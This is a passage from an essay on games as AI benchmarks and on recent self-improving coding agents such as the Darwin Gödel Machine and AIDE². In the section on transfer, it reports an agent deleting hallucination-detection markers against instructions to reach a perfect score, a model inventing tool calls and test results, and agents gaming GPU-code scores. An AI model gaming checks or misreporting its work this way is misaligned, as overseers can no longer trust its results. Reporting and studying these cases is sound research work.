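Excellent average results often hid weaknesses. An amateur beat a top-ranked KataGo program after learning a trick, one team beat OpenAI Five ten times, and some Atari programs failed when the paddle changed colour. Checkers is the exception because Chinook can no longer lose.

### Was it a curriculum?

The sequence of games was not a curriculum for the programs, if a curriculum needs one learner that carries its skills from task to task. The closest case was within a single game, where OpenAI kept training one network through repeated changes to Dota 2, but a network trained from scratch played better.

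Research on the different games overlapped. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Canaan et al., 2020) traces the proposal to use real-time strategy games, the family that includes StarCraft, to 2003. It dates the first organised contests between programs for such games to 2006, ten years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Poker researchers developed their own methods while others were working on Go.

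Most of the expertise that accumulated passed from one game to the next through researchers who worked on several projects. Silver worked on MoGo before AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead developers, had already spent about ten years on computer Go, according to Antonoglou. Vinyals had helped write a prize-winning StarCraft bot nine years before AlphaStar, and Schmid and Moravčík went from DeepStack to a program that played chess and Go as well as poker. Researchers also repeatedly used self-play, learned values and tree search, but had to adapt them to each new game.

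Hardware advances also accumulated, though few came from game-playing research. Deep Blue's chips worked only for chess. The graphics processors that later trained neural networks came from the video game industry, which first needed them to draw 3D scenes quickly, as Risi and Preuss note. Games helped AI here by creating a consumer market for these processors, regardless of whether any program could play the games.

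In *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, Cohn asks whether contests that get a little harder every year could eventually lead to human-level intelligence. People arguably learn this way, through graded school examinations, but Cohn leaves the question open for AI. In school the same pupil sits each examination, whereas no single program worked its way through the series of games. The games were therefore more of a curriculum for the researchers than for their programs, and only a loose one, since nobody planned the series and different teams worked on different games at the same time.

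### Why people chose these games

A team might choose a game because it exposes a weakness in current methods, because it looks winnable, or because a win would attract attention. Samuel's reasons were scientific, as he wanted to study learning with few complications. The 2003 case for real-time strategy games was that they posed several problems then fundamental in AI. OpenAI likewise picked Dota 2 partly because it expected existing methods to fail there, and was surprised when they worked.

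Chess offered both prestige and prize money. According to Ensmenger, Simon wrote in 1973 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". The Computer History Museum traces this view to a Western philosophical tradition that ranked logic and mathematics above bodily, emotional and social abilities. Peterson (1997) reports that Deep Blue's team received the $100,000 computer chess prize that computer scientist Edward Fredkin had established in 1980.

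Antonoglou gives two reasons for choosing Go as a target. A Go program could play against the best human players, so a win would clearly show that DeepMind had the strongest player in the world. The goal also seemed "within reach" after recent progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning. The interviewer recalled Antonoglou once mentioning a third reason, that Google needed a test customer for its new TPUs.

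François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought publicity was the real motive. In remarks quoted by VentureBeat, he said that researchers would be doing something else if the public weren't interested in "flashy 'milestones'". IBM's checkers program was already getting publicity in 1960, when it appeared in a television special, according to Fast Company Middle East. OpenAI looked for candidates among the most popular games on Twitch, but popularity also had practical benefits, since it brought professional opponents and a well-maintained game. Teams rarely give publicity as a reason, but their own statements are poor evidence that it didn't matter.

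Mike Cook, an AI researcher and game designer, told VentureBeat that a good target needs a clear result to beat, must be at least vaguely familiar to people who don't play games, and must feel meaningful to win. Chess and Go met all three conditions. A shooting game such as *Call of Duty* fails the last one, because people expect computers to have fast reactions. A game that looks very complex can also be a poor test. Noam Brown noted that *Counter-Strike*, another shooting game, involves teamwork, long-term planning and hidden information, yet simple bots have beaten people at it since the 1990s by aiming quickly and accurately.

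So the famous targets usually satisfied several motives at once. They were hard enough for a win to look like progress, but close enough that a team could hope to win within a few years. Cohn similarly recommends that AI competitions set tasks that the best systems can at least partly do. Researchers favoured games with exact rules, automatic scoring and easy practice, and they took up the big ones when a win seemed possible. In 2010, for example, Vinyals thought it was too early to use machine learning on StarCraft. The long run of victories is therefore weaker evidence of how AI would have done on problems that nobody had selected in this way.

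### Chollet's argument about skill

Chollet's main objection to the games, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), was that winning them measures the wrong thing. He notes that people treat skill at chess as a sign of intelligence, which is reasonable for human players. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using a general ability that would work on other things too.

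A machine can become skilled at a task without getting any better at handling something new. Its developers can build in what they know about the task, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or let it practise almost without limit, as OpenAI did with 45,000 years of Dota 2. Chollet calls this "buying" skill, with prior knowledge in the first case and data in the second.

Chollet gives the example of a program that only stores situations, each with a good action attached. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored situation and repeats its action. If the game's software can produce unlimited examples, the store will eventually cover almost everything that can happen in the game, and the program will play superbly. But it will be no better at anything unlike its examples, because adding entries never changes how it measures similarity.

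Newell wrote in 1973 that chess draws on planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Chollet agrees that people can learn chess using such general abilities, but says early researchers were wrong to assume that a machine would need them too. He attributes the intelligence behind Deep Blue to its engineers, who could have applied it to a different problem, and sees the program as only a record of what they had worked out.

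Chollet therefore proposes to define intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*. A test would measure how well a system learns new tasks, allowing for its prior knowledge, the amount of practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from that practice. Neither the system nor its developers should know the tasks in advance. *CommAI* (2017) had already argued that focusing on a single game draws effort away from general skills and towards strategies for that game. It also argued that pooling many games would not be enough, because the result would be a "ragtag collection" with no clear aim.

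Some of Chollet's evidence needs correcting. He wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, AlphaZero had found no application outside board games, but AlphaProof has since become one. He also wrote that ordinary players had found ways to beat OpenAI Five reliably within days, but fewer than one team in a hundred beat it at all. These corrections don't affect his argument. The later Atari experiments support it, because programs with enormous amounts of practice at a game failed at easier versions of it.

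Defenders of games reply that the goal was the learning method, not the trained program. Hassabis told VentureBeat in 2018 that games were "a very convenient proving ground" for algorithms that DeepMind meant to use on real problems. On this view, AlphaZero was important because it learned three games with one procedure, and because a later system could use that procedure to prove theorems.

This is a good answer to the claim that the games produced nothing general. But it leaves Chollet's central claim intact, because a match against a champion tests the trained program and reveals little about the method. A better test of the method is how much practice and human work the next task requires. By that standard, there has been progress that match results do not show. Agent57's successor passed the same Atari baselines with about 1/200 of the practice, and Ataraxos played Stratego better than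 DeepNash at a small fraction of the training cost.

Efficiency may not be all there is to intelligence either. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether such a broad everyday concept can be reduced to efficiency, but accepts that learning efficiently is one way of showing intelligence.

Chollet's paper also introduced a set of puzzles called ARC, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games is much closer to what Chollet asked for than any win over a champion. But Astra had first learned from an enormous amount of text, and the score isn't adjusted for that experience.

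### Can a match between a person and a machine be fair?

Canaan and colleagues object to the contests themselves. They list seven respects in which a match can be unequal:

| Kind of fairness | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side can see | OpenAI Five received numbers that people had to click on units to find |
| Output | Speed and precision of action | AlphaStar pulled damaged Stalkers back just before they died |
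| Experience | Time spent practising | OpenAI Five played for 45,000 years |
| Knowledge | Reference material | Deep Blue had an opening book and endgame databases |
| Computing | Processing power | Nobody agrees how to measure a brain against 480 chess chips |
| Psychological | Nerves and tiredness | Kasparov could be rattled, Deep Blue could not |
| Common sense | Knowledge of the wider world | A person guesses that coins are good and fire is bad |

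The last kind usually favours people. Rules can narrow some of the gaps, as when DeepMind restricted AlphaStar to a camera view and limited its speed, but each correction raises further questions. Deep Blue could try out moves on boards in its memory, so perhaps Kasparov should have had spare boards to do the same, and the same opening books. If every outside aid were allowed, the person could consult the same program, which would then be playing itself. There is also no clear point at which to stop taking aids away from the machine, because everything a computer does is calculation.

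Canaan and colleagues conclude that a contest could be completely fair only if the opponent had a human body and a human life, so no win at a single game can show human-level intelligence. Matches between people aren't completely equal either. Their rules mostly cover input and output, while better preparation and steadier nerves count as part of a player's skill. A match against a machine can therefore still show who wins under the agreed conditions, and Canaan and colleagues don't regard such results as meaningless. They add that an advantage that is unfair in a game, such as acting very quickly, may be what people want from a machine elsewhere.

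Madan puts less weight on experience. Evolution has prepared people for many tasks in ways that are hard to measure, so Madan thinks comparing practice hours is not very informative and would rather compare the strategies each side uses. Madan also found a problem with the human baseline in DeepMind's Atari results. "Human level" meant the level of a "professional human games tester", who seems to have been one person and was probably not an expert at any of the games. In Seaquest this tester scored 20,182, while the record on a website with strict reporting rules was 276,510. In Kangaroo the figures were 3,035 and 47,800. Researchers could have fixed this by recruiting better players.

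### Would AI have got here without the games?

Deep learning and reinforcement learning might have advanced as far without games, through work on speech, images and text. This can't be tested directly, but there is evidence about parts of the history.

Deep learning probably did not need the games. Risi and Preuss list image recognition, speech recognition and drug discovery among the fields where it overtook older methods. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, recalls that AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had turned the field towards neural networks before the Atari work began. But Antonoglou recalls that in 2015 and 2016 most people were still very sceptical and thought deep learning was a passing fad. Both may be right if the doubts by then were mostly about programs that act, which had fewer successes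 than programs that recognise things.

Karpathy calls the years researchers spent on reinforcement learning in games "a misstep". On useful tasks, a program that starts with no knowledge has the same problem as in Montezuma's Revenge, because random key presses almost never earn a reward. In Karpathy's view, developers had to train a language model first and build agents on top of it. *The Second Half* tells a similar story about OpenAI, which mastered Dota 2 but never came close to building a program that could use a computer or browse the web. OpenAI lacked the prior knowledge that a model gets from text. GPT-6 Astra's range of abilities is good evidence for this view.

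But Karpathy's own project at OpenAI avoided ordinary games and tried to train a program to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. By his account, it also came far too early. So the mistake seems to have been trying to build general agents before there were language models, more than choosing games. Games were among the few tasks on which reinforcement learning could make progress at the time.

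Games contributed more to reinforcement learning than to deep learning. Antonoglou's example is PPO, which researchers tried out on Atari games and simulated robots before OpenAI used it for ChatGPT. Simulated robots alone might have been enough for this testing, but researchers needed somewhere to test such algorithms cheaply. A game gives a score after every attempt, while OpenAI had to pay people to compare a language model's answers.

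AlphaZero's combination of self-play, learned values and tree search is the hardest to imagine developing without games. Recognising speech or images involves no opponent and no sequence of moves to search. Proving theorems is more like a game, so mathematics might have led researchers to something similar, but probably later, without the years of work that Go programmers had put into tree search.

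The games may also have slowed the field. Karpathy remembers two to four years in which everyone was doing reinforcement learning on games, and Ensmenger makes a similar complaint about chess in the 1970s. Some of the researchers Karpathy describes might otherwise have started on language models sooner, but they would not have gained much before 2017, when researchers working on translation introduced the transformer. Without the work on games, language models would most likely have arrived at about the same time. The reinforcement learning that makes them better at reasoning and using tools would most likely have arrived somewhat later, though how much later is a guess.

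## What the game sequence suggests about self-improving systems

Game-playing programs advanced through two separate loops. Within each game, such as chess, a program played, learned from the results and played again, and self-play let it do this without human lessons. Between games, people decided that chess was finished, chose Go and worked out how to test programs on it. Choosing and setting up the next game remained a human job, and it is part of what Leibo and colleagues called the "problem problem".

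Training changed the weights in AlphaZero's network, but DeepMind's researchers had to redesign the program to produce MuZero. A self-improving system that can rewrite its own code could do some of that redesigning itself. It still needs a benchmark to measure whether a rewrite helped, and somebody has to provide one.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In 2003 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will be an improvement. In practice, nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on a benchmark.

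Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model in a simple harness that lets it run commands and edit files. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent can rewrite only the harness. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
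4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well enough.
5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The system favours parents that score well and have few offspring. In a simplified version of the rule, an agent's chance of selection is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that solves 40 per cent of the tasks and has three offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30 per cent and has none gets 0.30, so the system is three times as likely to pick the weaker agent. Keeping weaker agents proved useful, because the best SWE-bench agent's lineage included two drops in score.

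Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench tests whether a program can fix real problems in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, and from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark it rose less, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. One would expect this, because the agent that scores best out of many on a small set of tasks is usually a little lucky.

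The successful changes were practical. The first agent could only replace whole files, while later ones could view selected lines and replace specific text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write every change, progress soon tapered off, so the improved agents seem to have been better at improving the code.

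### Transfer, and a perfect score that solved nothing

Zhang and colleagues also tested the evolved agents with other language models and on the benchmark that each had not used:

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
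| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one that evolved on Polyglot itself. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Even so, these agents showed more transfer than the earlier champion game-playing programs. But all these tests involve programming, and the language model inside the harness could already program in many languages.

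In another experiment, the system cheated. During long tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a tool call and its results, such as a report that all the tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix this. The harness recorded every real tool call with special markers, and a detector identified imitation calls by checking whether the markers also appeared in the model's own text.

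One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two rewrites. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The detector then found nothing, even though the model could still invent tool calls. Another agent reduced invented tool calls without cheating and scored 1.67. The agents could not see the detector's code, and Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see it. As with the copied StarCraft bot, what had happened could not be seen from the score alone.

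### The successors of 2026

Later systems have much higher reported scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists several, but the systems used different language models and were tested on different selections of tasks. The highest SWE-bench score it lists is 78.3 per cent on 60 tasks, from *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Earlier systems based each rewrite on the log of one failed attempt. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare an agent's attempts at two different tasks, or its failure at a task with another agent's attempt at the same task.

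Its starting agent solved 68.3 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score, so most of the progress between the two systems probably came from a newer language model. The method's contribution is clearer on 60 Polyglot tasks, where its score rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, compared with 77.9 per cent for the next-best method with the same number of tests.

The strongest evidence for self-improvement comes from AIDE², a system from Weco AI, because its gains held up on very different tasks. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used it to improve an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model or finding a faster algorithm. Every version of the agent had the same dollar budget for each task, so better results had to come from better spending. The agent saw a public score as it worked,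 but the system kept a rewrite of the agent only if it raised the average of separate, private scores.

In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in the search. One involved weather-forecasting software, which none of the selection tasks covered.

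The final agent also gamed its scores less often. In 38 tests of writing code for graphics processors, it did so in 32 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the starting agent and 39 per cent for the engineers' agent. The difference between the final agent and the engineers' agent is only about three tests.

The word "recursive" needs some qualification here, because in the main run the engineers' agent proposed every rewrite and the agents it improved never took over that job. Srikanth and colleagues tested separately whether an improved agent would propose better rewrites. Over three runs each, the improved agent reached an average score of 0.780 in that role and the engineers' agent 0.782. Three runs are too few to rule out a modest advantage, but there is no sign yet that each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

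In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this question more directly by letting a system rewrite the procedure that proposes its changes. The system practised on reviewing papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot, and the researchers then applied the resulting procedure to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, it produced graders with a median accuracy of 63 per cent, while the original procedure typically produced none that worked. Part of that gain came simply from fixing the format of the answers, which had given the starting program a score of zero. When the whole system could keep improving for 200 rounds, the practised version reached 64 per cent and an unpractised one reached 61 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier practice therefore gave the system a head start but may not have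 raised the accuracy it could eventually reach.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to review the agents' work and lets these reviewers evolve along with the agents. At set points, a new reviewer can replace the old one if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known verdicts, and the system then discards the old reviewer's scores. On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, this produced an agent that solved 82.1 per cent of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for one from a search with fixed evaluation. Both used GPT-6 Astra, which solved 68.8 per cent in a standard harness at the same reasoning effort.

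| System | What it could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its harness | Language model, tasks, scoring, rule for choosing parents |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its harness | The same, and the kinds of comparison it could make |
| AIDE² | The harness of a research agent | Language models, tasks, scoring and, in the main run, the program that proposed changes |
| Hyperagents | Its harness and its procedure for proposing changes | Language model, tasks, scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents |
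| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Its harness and its reviewers | Language model, tasks, examples for testing the reviewers |

These systems have automated much of the improvement loop within a benchmark, including some of the engineering that people did between AlphaGo and MuZero. None of them chose to switch from programming to another field. Zhang and colleagues list the fixed set of tasks as a limitation of hyperagents, and say that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

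### Can a ladder of benchmarks go on indefinitely?

People may be able to keep adding harder benchmarks for as long as a system needs them. This has become easier now that language models can write simple games. A new benchmark can also help a system with tasks beyond it. When Iacob and colleagues put a progressively larger obstacle in the path of a simulated walking robot, all five runs produced agents that could also design a reward for jumping, compared with three of five runs without the obstacle.

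The history of games also provides some support. Researchers did not choose Go in order to prove theorems, but AlphaProof later used a method that came out of work on Go. A series of targets can therefore produce methods that are more general than any one target, provided that someone notices where else they would work, as researchers did in the past.

The main difficulty is that games offered exact scores at almost no cost. AlphaZero could get through millions of games in a few hours. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to test 80 new agents on SWE-bench, and those scores were rough. If an agent has a chance p of solving each of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

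√(p(1 − p) / n)

If an agent has a 0.75 chance of solving each task, its score on 60 tasks has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. Scores of 78 and 73 per cent therefore give little reason to prefer the first agent to the second. More tests would help, but Srikanth and colleagues could not run enough to settle whether their improved agent was better at making improvements.

Chess has clear winners and programming has tests that a program passes or fails, but the quality of a scientific paper is harder to judge. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also evolved agents that write scientific papers, and four automated reviewers judged the results. One reviewer accepted 5 per cent of the best agent's papers and another accepted 86 per cent. The average acceptance rate was nearly twice that of a rival system, but the reviewers disagreed so much that it is hard to know whether the papers were better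 science.

David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, are more optimistic. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they expect agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience, whereas today's language models learn mostly from human data. They acknowledge that game programs worked on closed problems with precisely defined rewards, and that most real problems are different, so they propose basing rewards on measurable effects in the world. An agent that helps someone get fit, for example, could learn from the person's heart rate and sleep.

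The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* links this to Sutton's 2019 argument that the biggest advances came from machines that learned with huge computing power and little built-in knowledge. Go fits that argument well, but StarCraft fits it less well because AlphaStar relied on human games throughout its training.

If a system's rewards came from measurements in the world, such as a person's sleep and heart rate, people wouldn't have to judge every answer. But someone would still have to choose fitness as the goal and decide how much each measurement should count. A system rewarded for good readings might also learn to improve the readings without improving the person's health, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers used to detect its hallucinations.

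### Programs that make their own challenges

Researchers have been trying to automate the choice of challenges since before language models could write code. In a 2019 OpenAI experiment, two teams of AI agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a reward when no seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned one otherwise. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get in. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could move. The seekers next found that a quirk of the simulated physics let them ride on top of a box, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

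Nobody had designed these lessons, so they were an autocurriculum of the kind Leibo and colleagues had described. The reported sequence ended after six stages. The researchers also gave the trained networks five new tasks involving memory and moving objects, and the earlier practice helped them learn three. People had chosen the objects, the physics and the reward, and the players could not invent a different game.

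POET, a 2019 system from Uber's AI laboratory, changed its own tasks as it trained. It trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses while making altered copies of the courses. It kept a new course only if the current walkers found it neither too easy nor too hard, and it regularly tried walkers from one course on the others. Some walkers eventually crossed terrain that the same learning algorithm could not master when it trained on that terrain from scratch. But a few numbers, such as gap width and stump height, described each course, so POET eventually ran out of courses that were really new. A 2020 version with a more flexible way of drawing terrain kept producing new courses for longer, though every task was still to walk across uneven ground.

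DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, had far more variety. Its software generated 3D worlds and combined simple conditions, such as holding one object or standing near another, into goals for one or more players. Each program in the final generation trained on about 3.4 million different tasks, which the system selected to suit the program's current ability. The trained programs could make some progress on nearly all the generated test tasks that a person could do. They could also take part in hand-written test games such as capture the flag, but taking part is a much lower standard than playing well. Every goal was also a combination of conditions that DeepMind had listed in advance.

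Language models can describe a much wider range of tasks. In OMNI-EPIC, a model proposes a new task for a simulated robot and writes the code for its environment and reward. A model then judges whether the task is interestingly different from earlier ones, drawing on human writing about what is interesting. The researchers supplied the robot and the physics simulator. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that the agents in such systems do not rewrite the method that improves them. OMNI-EPIC and the Darwin Gödel Machine therefore automate different parts of the process.

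Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, has one language model write problems and solve them. It writes a short program, then has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or work out the program from examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right. If the model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, the reward for having written the problem is

r = 1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and 0 otherwise

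A problem solved in one attempt out of four gets a reward of 0.75, one solved in three out of four gets 0.25, and one that is impossible or always solved gets nothing. This pushes the model towards problems that it can only just solve. Training this way raised a seven-billion-weight Qwen model's average score from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent on mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent on programming tests. However, it was a base model, and such models also improved at mathematics by practising simple board and card games. The three types of problem were chosen because code could check the answers.

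R-Zero, also from 2025, shows what can happen without such a check. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another answers each one several times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. Scores on mathematics and general reasoning rose at first. But as the questions got harder, the share of majority answers that were right fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. The system was increasingly training on its own mistakes, and its performance declined with further rounds.

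DeepMind's SIMA 2, which plays 3D video games, uses the general-purpose model Gemini to propose tasks and score its attempts. This method improved its play in games it had not trained on, without further human demonstrations. People still chose the games, and the scores depended on Gemini's judgement. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining this kind of task generation with hyperagents, so that the tasks change as the system improves.

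### Who decides which challenges are worth setting?

A program can easily generate endless tasks that nobody would learn anything from. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define what a better generator would have to do. An observer watches a system produce one thing after another, such as games or obstacle courses. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item number T after seeing the first t items. The system is *open-ended* for that observer if it meets two conditions:

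Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

Suppose someone has seen ten games from a series, and their error is 5 in predicting the twentieth game and 7 in predicting the thirtieth (the numbers are made up). The series is novel to them because later games are less like what they know. It is also learnable, because their error for the twentieth game falls to 2 after they have seen nineteen. Random static on a screen is not learnable, because watching more of it never makes the next frame easier to predict. The first version of POET would eventually stop being novel.

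The definition depends on the observer, since a series that keeps surprising a beginner may bore an expert. Hughes and colleagues suggest that people or language models could judge, and their definition also allows a system to be its own observer. They warn that novelty and learnability do not guarantee coverage. A system could produce new and learnable kinds of terrain forever without posing a problem in medicine. Meeting the definition would therefore not be enough to replace the people who chose chess, Go and StarCraft, because they also judged which problems were important.

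Hassabis sets a similar standard for invention. Move 37 was a new idea within Go, but he thinks true originality would mean inventing a game "as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go". In terms of the two loops, AlphaGo could not have invented the game in which it found that move.

Programs have invented games before. In the late 2000s Cameron Browne's program Ludi created new board games by combining and altering the rules of existing ones, and a publisher sold one of them, Yavalath. A player wins Yavalath by getting four pieces in a row but loses by getting three in a row first. Ludi tested its games by playing them against itself and measuring qualities such as drama and uncertainty. Browne had defined those qualities and used people's opinions of existing games to weight them.

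A modern system could measure part of what Hassabis is asking for. It could train players on a new game for longer and longer, and test whether those with more training kept beating those with less. If they did, there would still be something left to learn. Each candidate game would need a long training run, and many that passed would probably be deep but tedious. No similar test exists for elegance or for being worth studying, qualities that people discovered in Go by playing it for thousands of years.
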